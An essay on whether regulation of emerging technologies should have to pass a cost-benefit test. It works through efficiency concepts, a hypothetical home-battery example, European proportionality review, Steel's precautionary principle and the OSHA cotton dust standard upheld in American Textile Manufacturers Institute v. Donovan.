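# Should the Legal Means Used to Regulate Emerging Technologies Have to Pass a Cost-Benefit Test?

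## What it means for a legal means to be effective, and to be efficient

Cost-benefit analysis compares public decisions by adding up what people stand to gain from each option and subtracting what they stand to lose, with both expressed in money where possible. Governments use it for roads and dams, and many also use it for regulation. A cost-benefit test goes further by allowing a government to use a legal means only if its expected benefits exceed its expected costs. Supporters point out that the effort put into a poor rule could have done more good elsewhere. Critics reply that some of what people lose under a law, such as privacy, has no sensible price, and that officials seldom know enough to calculate the costs and benefits.

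A legal means is an instrument of law that a government uses to reach a regulatory aim, such as a ban, a licence, a reporting duty or a liability rule (which makes whoever causes a harm pay for it). A government can often pursue the same aim with any of these.

An emerging technology is one whose uses, benefits and harms are still changing and poorly known. The Institute for Manufacturing's *Emerging Technology*, a collection of definitions, includes a fuller one that Rotolo and colleagues proposed in 2015: the technology is radically novel, grows relatively fast, keeps a certain coherence over time and could change an economy or a society considerably, but its main impact lies in the future and so remains "somewhat uncertain and ambiguous". The uncertainty matters most to a regulator. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) names four features that make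 these technologies hard to regulate: little information at the start, continual change, the possibility of extreme outcomes (good or bad), and reactions to the rules themselves, such as circumvention or political backlash. Each makes a cost-benefit calculation less reliable. For example, an estimate goes out of date as the technology changes, and a rule with low expected costs may achieve little once companies find a way around it. The paper recommends that regulators plan from the outset to review and update their rules. It also treats regulation as a kind of technology that reduces some risks but brings harms of its own, so the costs of a rule deserve attention even when the danger is real.

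### Effectiveness

A legal means is effective if it achieves its aim to the required degree, whatever it costs. Lawyers also call a rule effective when people obey it or officials apply it. Giovanni Tuzet's *Effectiveness, Efficacy, Efficiency* uses "effectiveness" for this second sense and "efficacy" for achieving the purpose the rule's makers had, which corresponds to the definition used here.

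Obedience and success can come apart. Tuzet's example is theft. If judges convict and sentence every thief correctly, they are applying the law perfectly, yet the thefts have still happened, and preventing them was the point. A reporting duty for a new technology could fail in a similar way, with every company filing its forms on time and the accident rate unchanged. Tuzet also constructs an odd reverse case. Lawmakers impose an obligation on a group they want to marginalise, the group disobeys, and the punishments do the marginalising. There the law achieves its purpose through disobedience. (The case is also a reminder that an effective law can be a wicked one.)

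Tuzet observes that a law's purposes are those of the people who make and use it. One purpose can also serve another. The threat of punishment serves to deter theft, which serves to protect property, which may serve to protect people's autonomy. Anyone judging a rule has to choose one purpose in that chain and decide how fully the rule must achieve it. An aim such as "reduce accidents" is too vague for this and has to be made more specific, for example "halve accidents within five years."

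### Three things called efficiency

Judging whether a rule is efficient also means considering its costs, which may be economic or moral. Its economic cost is the resources and output that people give up because of it, including delayed or lost innovation. Its moral cost is the loss of liberty, privacy, fairness or rights, beyond its cost in money. People use "efficient" for three relations between a rule and its costs.

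One sense of efficiency is cost-effectiveness. A means is cost-effective if it achieves a given aim at the lowest cost. Tuzet calls the underlying idea productive efficiency, by analogy with a factory. A rule is efficient in this sense if no other rule would achieve the same result at a lower cost, or a better result at the same cost. A means can be cost-effective even if its aim is not worth pursuing.

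Another meaning of efficiency is that benefits exceed costs, but the benefits and the costs usually fall on different people. Economists have two criteria for such cases. A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off, each by their own preferences, and a situation is Pareto-optimal if no such improvement remains. Few people would object to a Pareto improvement, but regulations rarely qualify. A rule against a dangerous product, for example, leaves its manufacturer worse off, and that loss alone would block the rule under a strict Pareto requirement.

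The Kaldor-Hicks criterion is more permissive. A change satisfies it if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Suppose a rule is worth 100 to the residents near a factory and costs the factory's owners 60. The residents could pay the owners 70 and everyone would be better off. The criterion does not require this payment, but making it would turn the change into a Pareto improvement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Economic Analysis of Law* formally defines a distribution X as superior to a distribution Y if and only if some redistribution of X is Pareto-preferred to Y.

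Cost-benefit analysis is an attempt to apply Kaldor-Hicks in practice. The analyst finds out what each person would pay to have the rule, or to be rid of it, and adds up the answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the serious objection that what people would pay depends on what they have. A rich man may offer 1,000 to keep a gadget while his poor neighbour can offer only 50 to be free of its fumes, and the total will favour the gadget even if the fumes are ruining the neighbour's life. Passing the test therefore shows that a rule is worth more in money than it costs, but not that it makes people's lives go better on the whole. An analyst who cares about that has to look separately at who gains and who loses.

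The third relation is greatest net benefit. In the strict sense, the efficient means is the one whose benefits exceed its costs by the largest amount. A rule whose benefits exceed its costs may still be a poor choice if another rule would produce a larger surplus.

### How analysts put numbers on a rule

Most safety rules slightly reduce the risk of death for many people. To put a dollar value on that benefit, officials use the value of a statistical life, which in the United States is about $10 million or more. For example, if each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. The figure is based on small risks spread over many people, so it doesn't measure what anyone would pay to escape certain death or what a particular person's life is worth.

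Costs often come now and benefits later, so analysts also discount. Commentary on the federal guidance, published by the American Economic Association, describes discounting as working out how much less the same effect is worth when people experience it further in the future. Over long periods, the choice of rate matters a great deal. Damage of $1 million that a rule prevents fifty years from now counts for about $372,000 today at a rate of 2 per cent, $228,000 at 3 per cent and $34,000 at 7 per cent. In 2023 the Biden administration revised Circular A-4, the White House budget office's instructions to federal agencies on regulatory analysis. The revision replaced rates of 7 per cent for investment and 3 per cent for consumption with a single rate of 2 per cent, according to *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, by EDGI, a network that monitors federal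 environmental data. The office rescinded that version in February 2025 and reinstated the one from 2003, as *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2025) reports. A rule with distant benefits could therefore pass a cost-benefit test under one version and fail it under the other.

When nobody can estimate a rule's benefit, an analyst can use break-even analysis, which means calculating how large the benefit would have to be to cover the rule's costs and then judging whether a benefit of that size is plausible. If each life saved is valued at $10 million, a rule that costs $500 million a year breaks even if it prevents 50 deaths a year. A rule that costs $1 billion and guards against a disaster that would cost $1 trillion breaks even if it lowers the probability of the disaster by 0.1 percentage points.

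### A ban, a licence and a reporting duty

A hypothetical example shows how far the three kinds of efficiency can diverge. Suppose a new type of home battery sometimes catches fire, and a government could ban it, license its owners, or require manufacturers to report fires. Harm and cost are measured in the same units.

| Legal means | Harm averted | Economic cost | Net benefit | Net benefit if the licence also has a moral cost of 20 |
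| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban | 90 | 120 | −30 | −30 |
| Licence | 70 | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Reporting duty | 20 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| No rule | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the aim is to avert at least 60 units of harm, the ban and the licence are effective, but the reporting duty is not. The licence costs less than the ban, so it is the cost-effective means. It also has the largest net benefit. It averts 50 more units of harm than the reporting duty and costs 35 more, a net gain of 15. The ban averts 20 more units of harm than the licence but costs 80 more, a net loss of 60.

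Much of this depends on the aim the government set. If it had wanted to avert at least 80, only the ban would have been effective. The ban would then also have been cost-effective, as the only and therefore cheapest effective means, but it would still have been inefficient, because it would have cost 30 more than it saved.

(Ratios can mislead here. The reporting duty averts four units of harm for each unit of cost and the licence only 1.75, so an official who ranked the options by ratio would choose the reporting duty and give up 15 units of net benefit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the legal scholar Richard Posner's early theory of how judges should choose rules did use a ratio of benefits to costs.)

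Now suppose the licence lets inspectors enter owners' homes without notice, the government counts that loss of privacy as a moral cost of 20, and the other two means have no moral cost. The licence's net benefit falls to 10, below the reporting duty's 15. But the licence's benefits still exceed its costs, and it still costs less than the ban as a way of averting 60 units of harm, at 60 against 120. The moral cost therefore changes the answer only for an official who seeks the greatest net benefit.

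The figure of 20 is hard to establish because privacy has no market price. Break-even analysis helps a little. The licence has a higher net benefit than the reporting duty as long as its moral cost is below 15, and its net benefit is positive as long as that cost is below 30. Officials may find it easier to say whether the intrusion is worse than a loss of 15 than to say exactly how bad it is. Neither threshold will satisfy someone who thinks certain rights are constraints that no ordinary gain can outweigh, because on that view the intrusion does not belong in the calculation.

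### Proportionality in European law

European courts review laws with a test that contains some of these ideas under other names. The Court of Justice stated the test concisely in *The Queen/Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food, ex parte FEDESA and Others* (1990), a case about a European ban on giving certain hormones to farm animals. A ban on an economic activity is lawful only if it meets three conditions. It must be appropriate for achieving a legitimate objective (suitability). It must also be necessary for that objective, so lawmakers who can choose between several appropriate measures must take the least onerous (necessity). Finally, its disadvantages must not be disproportionate to its aims (balance). The test also applies to financial charges on businesses. The Court had used nearly the same words about them a year earlier in *Schräder*, as the Max Planck Encyclopedia of European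 Private Law's *Principle of Proportionality* records.

Quimbee's case summary, *R v. Minister of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food ex parte Fedesa*, sets out the objections that opponents of the hormone ban raised at each step. They argued that the ban was inappropriate, because nobody could enforce it and it fed a dangerous black market; that it was unnecessary, because educating consumers would address their worries better; and that its disadvantages outweighed its benefits. But the Court upheld the ban. It gave lawmakers wide discretion and would have struck down the measure only if it had been manifestly inappropriate to its objective.

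*Principles and methods for increasing efficiency in public law*, a chapter in a book on the economics of public law, translates the proportionality test into economic terms. Suitability becomes effectiveness, and necessity becomes cost-effectiveness, meaning that no other measure would serve the same purpose at a lower cost. Balance becomes the Kaldor-Hicks criterion, which requires the benefits to exceed the costs to other interests. This reading has some judicial support. In *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002), a case about a ban on an antibiotic, the European Court of First Instance called cost-benefit analysis "a particular expression of the principle of proportionality".

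The translation works well for suitability and necessity, except that "least onerous" naturally refers to the burden on the people under the rule, and a measure that is light for them may be expensive for everyone else. It works less well for balance, because a rule whose costs slightly exceed its benefits fails Kaldor-Hicks, but few judges would call it disproportionate. The same chapter describes a French decision that applied a looser standard than requiring benefits to exceed costs. In *Ville nouvelle Est* (1971), the court allowed public projects that required compulsory purchase of land as long as their costs were not "excessive" compared with their benefits.

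In the battery case, if the aim is to avert 60 units of harm, the licence would pass the European test. It is suitable, it is less onerous than the ban (at least on the figures in the table), and the 70 units of harm it averts are not out of proportion to its cost of 40, or 60 if the loss of privacy is counted. Judges who apply the test do not look for the greatest net benefit among all possible laws. The reporting duty has the greatest net benefit once privacy is counted, but they would not reject the licence for that reason, because the reporting duty does not achieve the aim.

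### Steel's precautionary principle

The precautionary principle holds that governments may act against a serious danger before science has fully established it. Even its best-known version refers to efficiency. Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration provides that lack of full scientific certainty is no reason for postponing "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Critics argue that such versions are trivial, since no reasonable person demands complete certainty, and that stronger versions contradict themselves. If every plausible serious harm calls for precaution, and regulations can also do serious harm, the principle both recommends and forbids regulating.

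Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, tries to save the principle from this dilemma. On his account, lawmakers facing a serious environmental threat should first avoid any decision rule that lets scientific uncertainty paralyse them. They then choose a specific version of the principle by specifying how bad the harm must be, how good the evidence must be, and what precaution follows. Under one version he mentions, if there is some scientific evidence that an activity will lead to irreversible harm, an alternative should replace it where feasible. Finally, the precaution must be proportionate, which for Steel means that it meets two conditions, consistency and efficiency. A precaution is consistent if the version of the principle that justifies it does not also recommend against it. Efficiency requires preferring the less costly of the consistent precautions.

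Climate policy illustrates these conditions. Steel holds that climate change could be catastrophic, and that a carbon tax strong enough to limit it would reduce world output by an estimated 1 to 3.5 per cent by 2050, which is a real loss but not a catastrophe. A version of the principle that applies to catastrophes therefore supports the tax and does not also count against it. If the tax itself threatened a catastrophe, the same version would also oppose it, and the tax would fail the consistency condition.

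For Steel, an efficient precaution is one that achieves a fixed aim at the lowest cost, and the aim is to satisfy the chosen version of the precautionary principle. He does not require benefits to exceed costs. He rejects exclusive reliance on cost-benefit analysis because it permits a precaution only when someone can show that the expected benefits outweigh the expected costs, and under deep uncertainty that demand can delay action indefinitely. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* therefore counts Steel among those whose principle can conflict with standard cost-benefit analysis. If the battery fires counted as a catastrophe and the precaution had to be a serious restriction, the ban and the licence would both be candidates, and Steel's efficiency condition would select the licence. If the licence were impossible, the ban could go ahead at a net loss of 30, provided that its costs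 were not themselves catastrophic.

Much depends on that proviso. Neil Manson, who reviewed the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, objects that Steel never explains what makes something a health catastrophe or an economic catastrophe, or how to compare the two. He also suspects that the approach counts the same harms two or three times, since scientists would lean towards precaution when they assess a technology and regulators would do so again when they read the assessment. The objection about catastrophe seems more damaging. An agency could correct for double counting if it knew about it, but without a usable line between catastrophic and merely heavy costs, the consistency condition gives no answer in the hard cases. Steel's principle does at least take costs into account at two points, which is more than critics of precaution usually acknowledge.

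### Three strengths of constraint

Steel and the defenders of cost-benefit analysis disagree partly about what should happen after the costs and benefits have been estimated. Costs can constrain lawmakers to three different degrees.

The mildest requirement is a duty to consider costs. Lawmakers must find out what a rule would cost and take that cost seriously, but they may still adopt the rule. A government under this duty could choose the battery ban as long as it knew the ban would cost 30 more than it saved and could give reasons for its choice.

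A stronger constraint requires officials to use costs in ranking the options. According to the White House's *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, a primer on Circular A-4, American agencies should compare alternatives, including not regulating, design their rules to be as cost-effective as possible, and select the option with the greatest net benefit, while also considering how the gains and losses are distributed. This instruction doesn't apply where a statute requires a different approach. When the aim is fixed, officials use costs only to choose between the means that achieve it, as in the necessity step of the European test or in Steel's efficiency condition. When the aim is open, costs also help them decide what to aim for, so an official might choose the reporting duty and accept more fires.

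The strongest constraint is the cost-benefit test proper, a veto under which lawmakers may not adopt a rule whose costs exceed its benefits, however much they want what it would achieve. President Reagan's Executive Order 12291 of February 1981 came close to imposing this test on American agencies. It barred regulatory action, so far as the law permitted, unless the potential benefits outweighed the potential costs. Later orders softened the wording. The Yale Journal on Regulation's *Redline of 2023 OMB Draft Circular A-4* contains a passage in which the benefits of a regulation "justify its costs", which leaves room for benefits that nobody can express in money.

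A ranking also works as a veto when "no rule" is among the options, as it is for American agencies. A rule with a negative net benefit can then never rank first, so an official who follows the ranking strictly will never adopt it. A veto alone restricts the government less than a ranking does. In the battery case, it excludes only the ban and leaves the government free to choose between the licence and the reporting duty.

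The veto matters most when the aim is demanding. If a legislature insists on averting at least 80 units of harm, the ban is its only effective means, and a veto rules it out. The legislature must then accept more fires than it thinks tolerable, whereas without the veto it could pass the ban even though the ban costs more than it saves. Should a duty to consider costs, a ranking or a veto bind lawmakers in that position, or should they be free to decide that the extra safety is worth the loss?

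## The cotton dust standard: safety required without a cost-benefit test

The U.S. Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires the Secretary of Labor to regulate toxic substances so that, "to the extent feasible", no employee suffers material impairment of health, even over a whole working life of exposure. The Secretary acts through the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which must estimate what such a rule will cost and show that the industry can bear it, but may adopt a rule whose costs exceed its benefits. The Supreme Court confirmed this reading in *American Textile Manufacturers Institute, Inc. v. Donovan* (1981), over the objections of cotton manufacturers.

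Cotton spinning was an old technology, and observers in England had described the lung disease it causes as early as the 1820s. The case is useful because it lacks much of the uncertainty that surrounds a new technology. OSHA had measurements linking dust to disease, so the parties could argue about how much the cost of protecting workers should matter.

### The disease and the rule

Byssinosis, or brown lung, comes mainly from breathing cotton dust. In the first few years, symptoms such as a tight chest appear on Mondays, after a weekend away from the mill. Later they appear on other days too, and eventually they may persist even away from the dust. The worst grade is irreversible and resembles emphysema. A 57-year-old retired mill worker told a hearing about being too short of breath to go to church. According to estimates before the Court, at least 35,000 working and retired mill workers,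 one in twelve, had the most disabling form, and about 100,000 had the disease in some form.

The old federal limit was 1,000 micrograms of total dust per cubic metre of air, which in many operations meant about 500 micrograms of the fine dust that people inhale. In June 1978 OSHA limited fine dust to 200 micrograms in yarn manufacturing, 750 in weaving and 500 in most other processes. Mills had four years to comply, mainly through ventilation and better cleaning, and had to provide respirators in the meantime.

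Manufacturers had asked for a limit of 500 in yarn manufacturing, and a union had asked for 100. OSHA's data showed that about 25 per cent of yarn workers would have at least the mildest grade of byssinosis at 500 and about 13 per cent at 200. OSHA rejected the manufacturers' figure because mills could achieve a lower level, and the union's because mills could not reach it with the technology they had.

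OSHA put the total cost of compliance at $656.5 million, including $543 million for dust controls in textile mills. Its contractor, the Research Triangle Institute, had estimated $1.1 billion for those controls, but OSHA rejected that figure, partly because it included machines that processed only synthetic fibres. OSHA took the $543 million from an industry estimate that assumed weaker limits for spinning and weaving than the rule set. It considered that estimate too high for the weaker limits and therefore about right for the stricter ones. Justice Stewart dissented solely because OSHA had not relied on any estimate of what its actual rule would cost. The majority replied that the industry had not released the data needed for a better estimate. It added that the contractor had studied a stricter version of the rule, costing $2.7 billion, and had found no serious threat to the industry even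 at that cost.

### The benzene decision

OSHA had already lost one case over toxic substances. In 1978 it cut the workplace limit for benzene, an industrial chemical that can cause leukaemia, from 10 parts per million to 1. It had no data on how risk varied with dose. It presumed that no exposure to a carcinogen was safe and required the lowest feasible level. A federal appeals court struck the rule down. As the U.S. Supreme Court recounts in its opinion, the appeals court held that OSHA could not pursue "absolutely risk-free workplaces regardless of costs".

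The Supreme Court agreed with the result in 1980. It considered even the evidence of harm at 10 parts per million "sketchy at best", according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Industrial Union Dep't, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst* (1980). No opinion had a majority. The leading one required OSHA to find a significant risk of material health impairment before issuing a standard for a toxic substance, as the Washington Legal Foundation (2020) explains. The justices left open whether OSHA must also weigh costs against benefits. Only Justice Powell said it must, and four dissenters indicated that it need not.

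### The feasibility test, step by step

The two decisions together give OSHA a sequence of questions to answer.

OSHA must first show that the danger in the workplace is significant and that a change in practice would reduce it. It had only a presumption in the benzene case, but for cotton dust it had a study in which byssinosis rose steadily with the concentration of dust. The Court found it hard to imagine what more the agency could have done. According to a casebook on the open platform H2O, OSHA tried to satisfy the benzene opinion in all its later regulations.

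Once the risk is significant, OSHA looks for the most protective feasible standard. The standard must be technically feasible, meaning that the industry has or can get the equipment to meet it. The union's limit of 100 failed this test. Weaving got a looser limit than spinning partly because OSHA doubted that engineering controls would work in weaving "even with massive expenditures by the industry".

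The standard must also be economically feasible. OSHA took this to mean that the industry as a whole would stay profitable and competitive in the long run, even if some marginal employers closed. Its contractor estimated the effects on yarn production of a limit of 200 in every process. To keep their returns on investment, producers would have to raise prices by 0.22 to 6.25 cents per dollar of sales, and people would buy 1.68 per cent less cotton yarn. If prices could not rise, one of the six yarn-producing operations would lose money, and the other five would earn 1.4 to 3.9 per cent, compared with an average of 4.1 per cent before the rule. The Court did not decide whether a rule that threatened the survival of the whole industry could ever count as feasible.

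The Act may still forbid wasteful rules. It defines a safety standard as one that is "reasonably necessary or appropriate", and the Court suggested that this phrase would stop OSHA from requiring five respirators where one would reduce the risk by the same amount. So even under the feasibility test, OSHA may have to meet a cost-effectiveness requirement by choosing the cheapest way to reach a given level of protection. But it can't lower that level because of cost unless the cost would endanger the industry.

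The significant-risk test can defeat a rule, as it did for cottonseed mills. The appeals court sent that part of the standard back because OSHA had not shown that the mills could afford it. When OSHA reconsidered, it also had to apply the benzene decision. According to a brief by the U.S. Department of Justice, studies showed impaired lungs in a number of American cottonseed workers, but OSHA found too little evidence of a significant risk to tighten their limit, which stayed at 1,000.

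### Why the Court refused to add a cost-benefit test

The manufacturers wanted OSHA to show a "reasonable relationship" between a standard's costs and the risk it removed, but they did not ask for a strict calculation in dollars. The Court held, by five votes to three, that the Act did not require OSHA to show such a relationship.

Justice Brennan's opinion starts from the dictionary definition of "feasible", which is "capable of being done". A law that demands the greatest feasible protection has already settled how costs and benefits relate, because it puts workers' health above everything except the limits of what is achievable. When Congress wanted a comparison of costs and benefits, it said so, as in the Flood Control Act of 1936, which allows federal projects whose benefits "are in excess of the estimated costs". Brennan also gives the example of a cost-benefit analysis that favours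 a limit of 1,000 micrograms when 500 is feasible. If OSHA had to pass both tests, it would always end up at 1,000, and the words "to the extent feasible" would have no effect.

The debates in Congress supported the same conclusion, though the Court admitted that they were not crystal clear. Senator Dominick had feared that an earlier draft would "close every business in this nation", and the reference to feasibility was meant to address that fear. Senator Yarborough accepted that the costs would raise consumer prices and called this "the price we should pay".

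People still disagree about how much the decision restricts OSHA's use of cost-benefit analysis. Justice Rehnquist, in dissent, read it as leaving OSHA free to do such an analysis if it wished. But the majority wrote that a standard based on a different balance from the one Congress struck would conflict with the Act, so OSHA could presumably do the analysis but not weaken a rule because of it. Viscusi, DeMuth and Burnley (1994), in *Health and Safety Regulation*, take the stricter view that OSHA may not base its rules on a formal benefit-cost test. The ruling came only four months after President Reagan's order on cost-benefit analysis, and the Environmental Law Reporter (1981) concluded that the ruling cast serious doubt on such analysis as a basis for health standards. However, the Court was interpreting a statute and did not say whether Congress had chosen wisely.

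### What the rule cost and what it achieved

The main official assessment is OSHA's *Occupational Exposure to Cotton Dust* (2000), a notice that summarises the agency's review of its own rule. OSHA had predicted capital costs of $550 million in 1977 dollars, but the actual figure was $153 million. Many mills bought faster and cleaner machines, such as air-jet looms, instead of adding ventilation to old ones. Productivity in the industry grew by 2.5 per cent a year between 1972 and 1979, and by 3.5 per cent a year from then until 1991.

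The share of cotton textile workers with byssinosis fell from about 12 per cent just before the rule to about 0.68 per cent by the time of the review, or from some 12,000 people to 700. OSHA had predicted a much higher rate, 13 per cent, for yarn workers at the new limit, although the 13 and 0.68 per cent figures may not cover the same grades of the disease.

The rule probably doesn't account for all of the improvement. The rate had already fallen from about 20 per cent in the early 1970s, as some firms reacted to new studies and to the prospect of regulation. In 1978 OSHA itself had argued that mills were replacing old machinery anyway. If so, the rule caused less of the spending than the totals suggest, and less of the productivity growth. Everyone who commented during the review, including employers, wanted to keep the standard, but firms that have already paid for clean air have little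 reason to want new competitors exempted.

The economist Viscusi (1984) was more critical of the standard in *Cotton dust regulation*. He found that it had improved workers' health as expected and had cost much less than forecast, but its costs were still far higher than the estimated value of the results, and higher than the value workers themselves placed on them. He also found that much more efficient ways of getting comparable results were available. On this evidence, the rule was effective but neither cost-effective nor efficient, and a cost-benefit test would have blocked it.

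Public Citizen's *Five Rules That Save Workers' Lives*, a chapter by a consumer advocacy group, reports that OSHA's consultants expected annual costs of $171 million in 1977 dollars. If the rule is responsible for the whole fall of 11,300 cases, it breaks even when a year free of byssinosis for one worker is worth about $15,000. If annual costs turned out lower by the same proportion as capital costs, the figure drops to about $4,200. If the rule caused only half the improvement, both figures double. Either price looks low for a worker who would otherwise need oxygen to sleep, but it is much less obviously worth paying to spare someone a tight chest on Mondays. The totals do not show how many cases were of each kind.

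(OSHA later made the rule cheaper. OSHA's *Occupational Exposure to Cotton Dust* (1985) amended the standard to improve its cost-effectiveness while keeping full health protection, and the manufacturers' association and the textile workers' union sent in many identical recommendations. They could agree on avoiding waste without agreeing on what healthy lungs are worth.)

### The case for a cost-benefit test

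Money that a society spends on one danger is not available for another. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes this point in *Your Money or Your Life*, his New Republic review of *Priceless*, a book by Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling that attacks cost-benefit analysis. If $10 million can save a thousand lives in one programme, it seems perverse to spend it on another that saves one or two. The cotton manufacturers similarly argued to the Court that, without some weighing of costs against benefits, a single standard could use up resources that would protect workers better elsewhere.

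This argument overstates how much safety the money would have bought elsewhere. The mills were paying for compliance, so if OSHA had chosen the weaker limit, owners and customers would have kept the savings and would not have had to spend any of them on other hazards. The argument is stronger when applied to OSHA's own staff and time, which are limited. The Court thought it belonged there, under provisions that may let OSHA compare costs and benefits when deciding which hazards to tackle. An agency can rank hazards this way without making each rule pass a cost-benefit test.

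Ackerman and Heinzerling reply more boldly that although resources are ultimately limited, nobody has shown that health and safety spending is anywhere near the limit. Sunstein answers that regulators need to know what is best, not what is possible. That seems right, because the savings from a weaker rule would have benefited someone, even if only through cheaper towels, and an advocate of the strict rule has to explain why that benefit should count for so little.

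The costs may also fall on the people the rule is meant to help. Ackerman and Heinzerling suggest that employers would probably bear the cost of safer workplaces. Sunstein calls this far too simple, since consumers face higher prices and workers face fewer or worse-paid jobs. In *The Cotton Dust Standard*, Dyer (1986) also found that the costs and benefits spread far beyond the workplace.

In *Fairness versus Welfare* (2002), the law and economics scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell turned this kind of worry into a general argument. They hold that policy should depend only on how well off it makes people, because any other principle will sometimes recommend a policy that leaves everyone worse off. Suppose that mill workers would each give up at most $200 a year for cleaner air, and that providing it lowers each worker's wages by $300 a year. A rule that requires the cleaner air to protect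 their health makes them worse off by their own judgment. Nobody can defend the rule by distinguishing those who gain from those who lose, because they are the same people. The example has some empirical basis, since Viscusi found that workers valued the standard's results at less than they cost.

It does depend on where the $200 comes from. The usual evidence is the extra pay that workers get for dangerous jobs. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, would have governments step in mainly where people are misinformed about a risk or where it falls on outsiders. Cotton workers were misinformed, because doctors and officials in the United States did not recognise byssinosis as a distinct hazard of cotton mills until the early 1960s. For decades, no worker could have bargained over it knowingly. By the late 1970s the disease was better known, so workers' ignorance was a weaker reason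 to regulate, though a worker in a town with one mill still had little bargaining power.

Sunstein's remaining argument is that cost-benefit analysis makes regulation more honest. Whenever a government decides how far to reduce a risk, it puts an implicit price on the harm it leaves in place. OSHA did so when it accepted that about one yarn worker in eight would still fall ill. If officials state the price, the public can criticise it and compare it with the price in other rules. But officials can publish such a figure without being bound by it. OSHA's cost estimate was also more than three times too high, so if a veto had depended on it, the agency's decision would have rested on an error. This is a reason to publish the figures but to be careful about which decisions depend on them.

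### The case against

Cost-benefit analysis treats a society as if it were one large person. Someone who buys a car without an extra safety device reasonably accepts a small risk to save money, but in the cotton mills one group got the disease and another got the savings. The legal scholar Keating, in *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*, argues that a rule about risk must be justifiable to each group it affects, including the people who will be hurt, and that a favourable total does not justify the rule to them.

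Keating borrows an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. A piece of equipment has fallen on a television technician, who is in agony, and the only way to free him is to interrupt a match that tens of millions of people are watching. If each viewer would pay a little to keep watching, the total could exceed anything the technician could offer. Most people think the broadcast should stop anyway, because no viewer would lose anything comparable to what the technician is suffering. A cotton worker with ruined lungs is in roughly the technician's position, and a shopper who pays a few cents more for a shirt is in roughly the position of a viewer.

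The comparison is strong against the shopper but weaker against others who lose from the rule. OSHA expected some marginal mills to close, and a 50-year-old spinner who loses a job in a small town suffers more than a trivial inconvenience. Keating would call this a loss rather than a harm. By "harm" he means a condition, such as blindness or chronic pain, that impairs the normal powers people need whatever they want to do with their lives, and he thinks avoiding harm has priority over gaining benefits or avoiding ordinary losses. The distinction explains why a shop may take a rival's customers but not break the rival's arm. It does not settle every case, because long unemployment can also damage health, and someone has to count the harms when there are serious ones on both sides.

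The priority of harm is also a weaker reason for strict rules when the illness is mild. OSHA's figure of 13 per cent includes workers whose lungs reacted slightly to the dust and who had no lasting damage. OSHA treated even this grade as a significant health effect, with some reason, since mild cases can become disabling. But a defender of strict rules who relies on the image of a worker gasping for breath should know how many of the prevented cases were that severe.

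Steven Kelman, a political scientist, argued in a 1981 essay that an act can be right even when its costs exceed its benefits, and that asking what people would pay for something assumes they do not already have a right to it. If the air in a cotton mill belongs to the employer, a cost-benefit analyst would ask what workers would pay to have it cleaned. If workers have a right to clean air, the analyst would instead ask how much the employer would have to pay them to breathe dust, which is likely to be a good deal more. The analyst has to make a moral choice about which question to ask.

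### Willingness to pay and distributional weights

Using wage studies to set safety rules raises the same problem as the Kaldor-Hicks criterion, because what people will pay depends on what they have. The studies Sunstein describes imply an average value of $6.1 million per statistical life. But white workers were paid much more than African American workers for facing hazards at work, and some economists found that the value for union members was more than double that for other workers. An agency that used each group's own figure would protect badly paid workers less because they were badly paid. Using one figure for everybody avoids this, but that figure still comes from wages shaped by unequal bargaining.

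Distributional weights are a more thorough correction. The analyst multiplies each person's gains and losses by a weight that is higher for poorer people, because a dollar usually matters more to them. A common formula is

weight = (average income ÷ the person's income)^η,

where η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. With η = 1, someone on half the average income has a weight of 2.

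Suppose mill workers on half the average income would together pay 40 for cleaner air, and the rule costs 60. The rule fails an unweighted cost-benefit test by 20. Income weights raise the workers' gain to 80, but whether the rule then passes depends on the incomes of the people who pay for it.

| Who pays the cost of 60 | Weighted gain | Weighted cost | Weighted net benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
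| People on average incomes pay all of it | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| Workers pay 20 through lower wages, others pay 40 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Workers pay all of it through lower wages | 80 | 120 | −40 |

Weights can therefore allow a rule that would otherwise fail a cost-benefit test to pass if richer people pay for poorer people's safety. If the workers pay for it themselves, weighting rightly increases the rule's net cost.

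Kaplow and Shavell object to building any such corrections into regulation. As Keating reports their view, legal rules should make society as wealthy as possible, and redistribution should be left to the tax system. They argue that redistributing through a safety rule discourages work about as much as a tax does and also wastes resources. In the example, everybody would be better off if, instead of imposing the rule, the government taxed wealthier people by 50 and gave the money to the workers, who would have paid only 40 for the clean air.

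The practical objection is that governments rarely pass the tax that would compensate the losers from a particular rule, so a worker who loses the protection will usually get nothing in exchange. The moral objection is that money cannot repair damaged lungs. Keating allows cost-benefit reasoning for harms that money can make good, such as damage to a dock in a storm, where the shipowner who benefits can pay afterwards. With irreversible disease, the terms have to be fair before anyone is exposed. Distributional weights do not answer the moral objection, because they still let enough small gains outweigh a ruined life.

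### What "feasible" hides

Justice Rehnquist thought the word "feasible" hid a disagreement that Congress had failed to settle. Congress could have required a cost-benefit analysis, forbidden one or permitted one. Instead it wrote "to the extent feasible", which Rehnquist called a "legislative mirage" that took any form the beholder wanted. In his view, a legislature should make such a choice itself and not leave it to an agency.

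The majority's reading gives the word a usable meaning, but it still involves a judgement about cost. A limit of 100 micrograms would have prevented more disease than a limit of 200, and closing the mills would have prevented all of it. A regulator who stops at what the industry can survive is deciding that cheap and plentiful cotton is worth some cases of brown lung. Keating accepts this, and regards feasibility as harder to defend than a plain requirement of safety because it gives up some safety to keep an activity going. He thinks it is justified only where the activity is worth that loss of safety.

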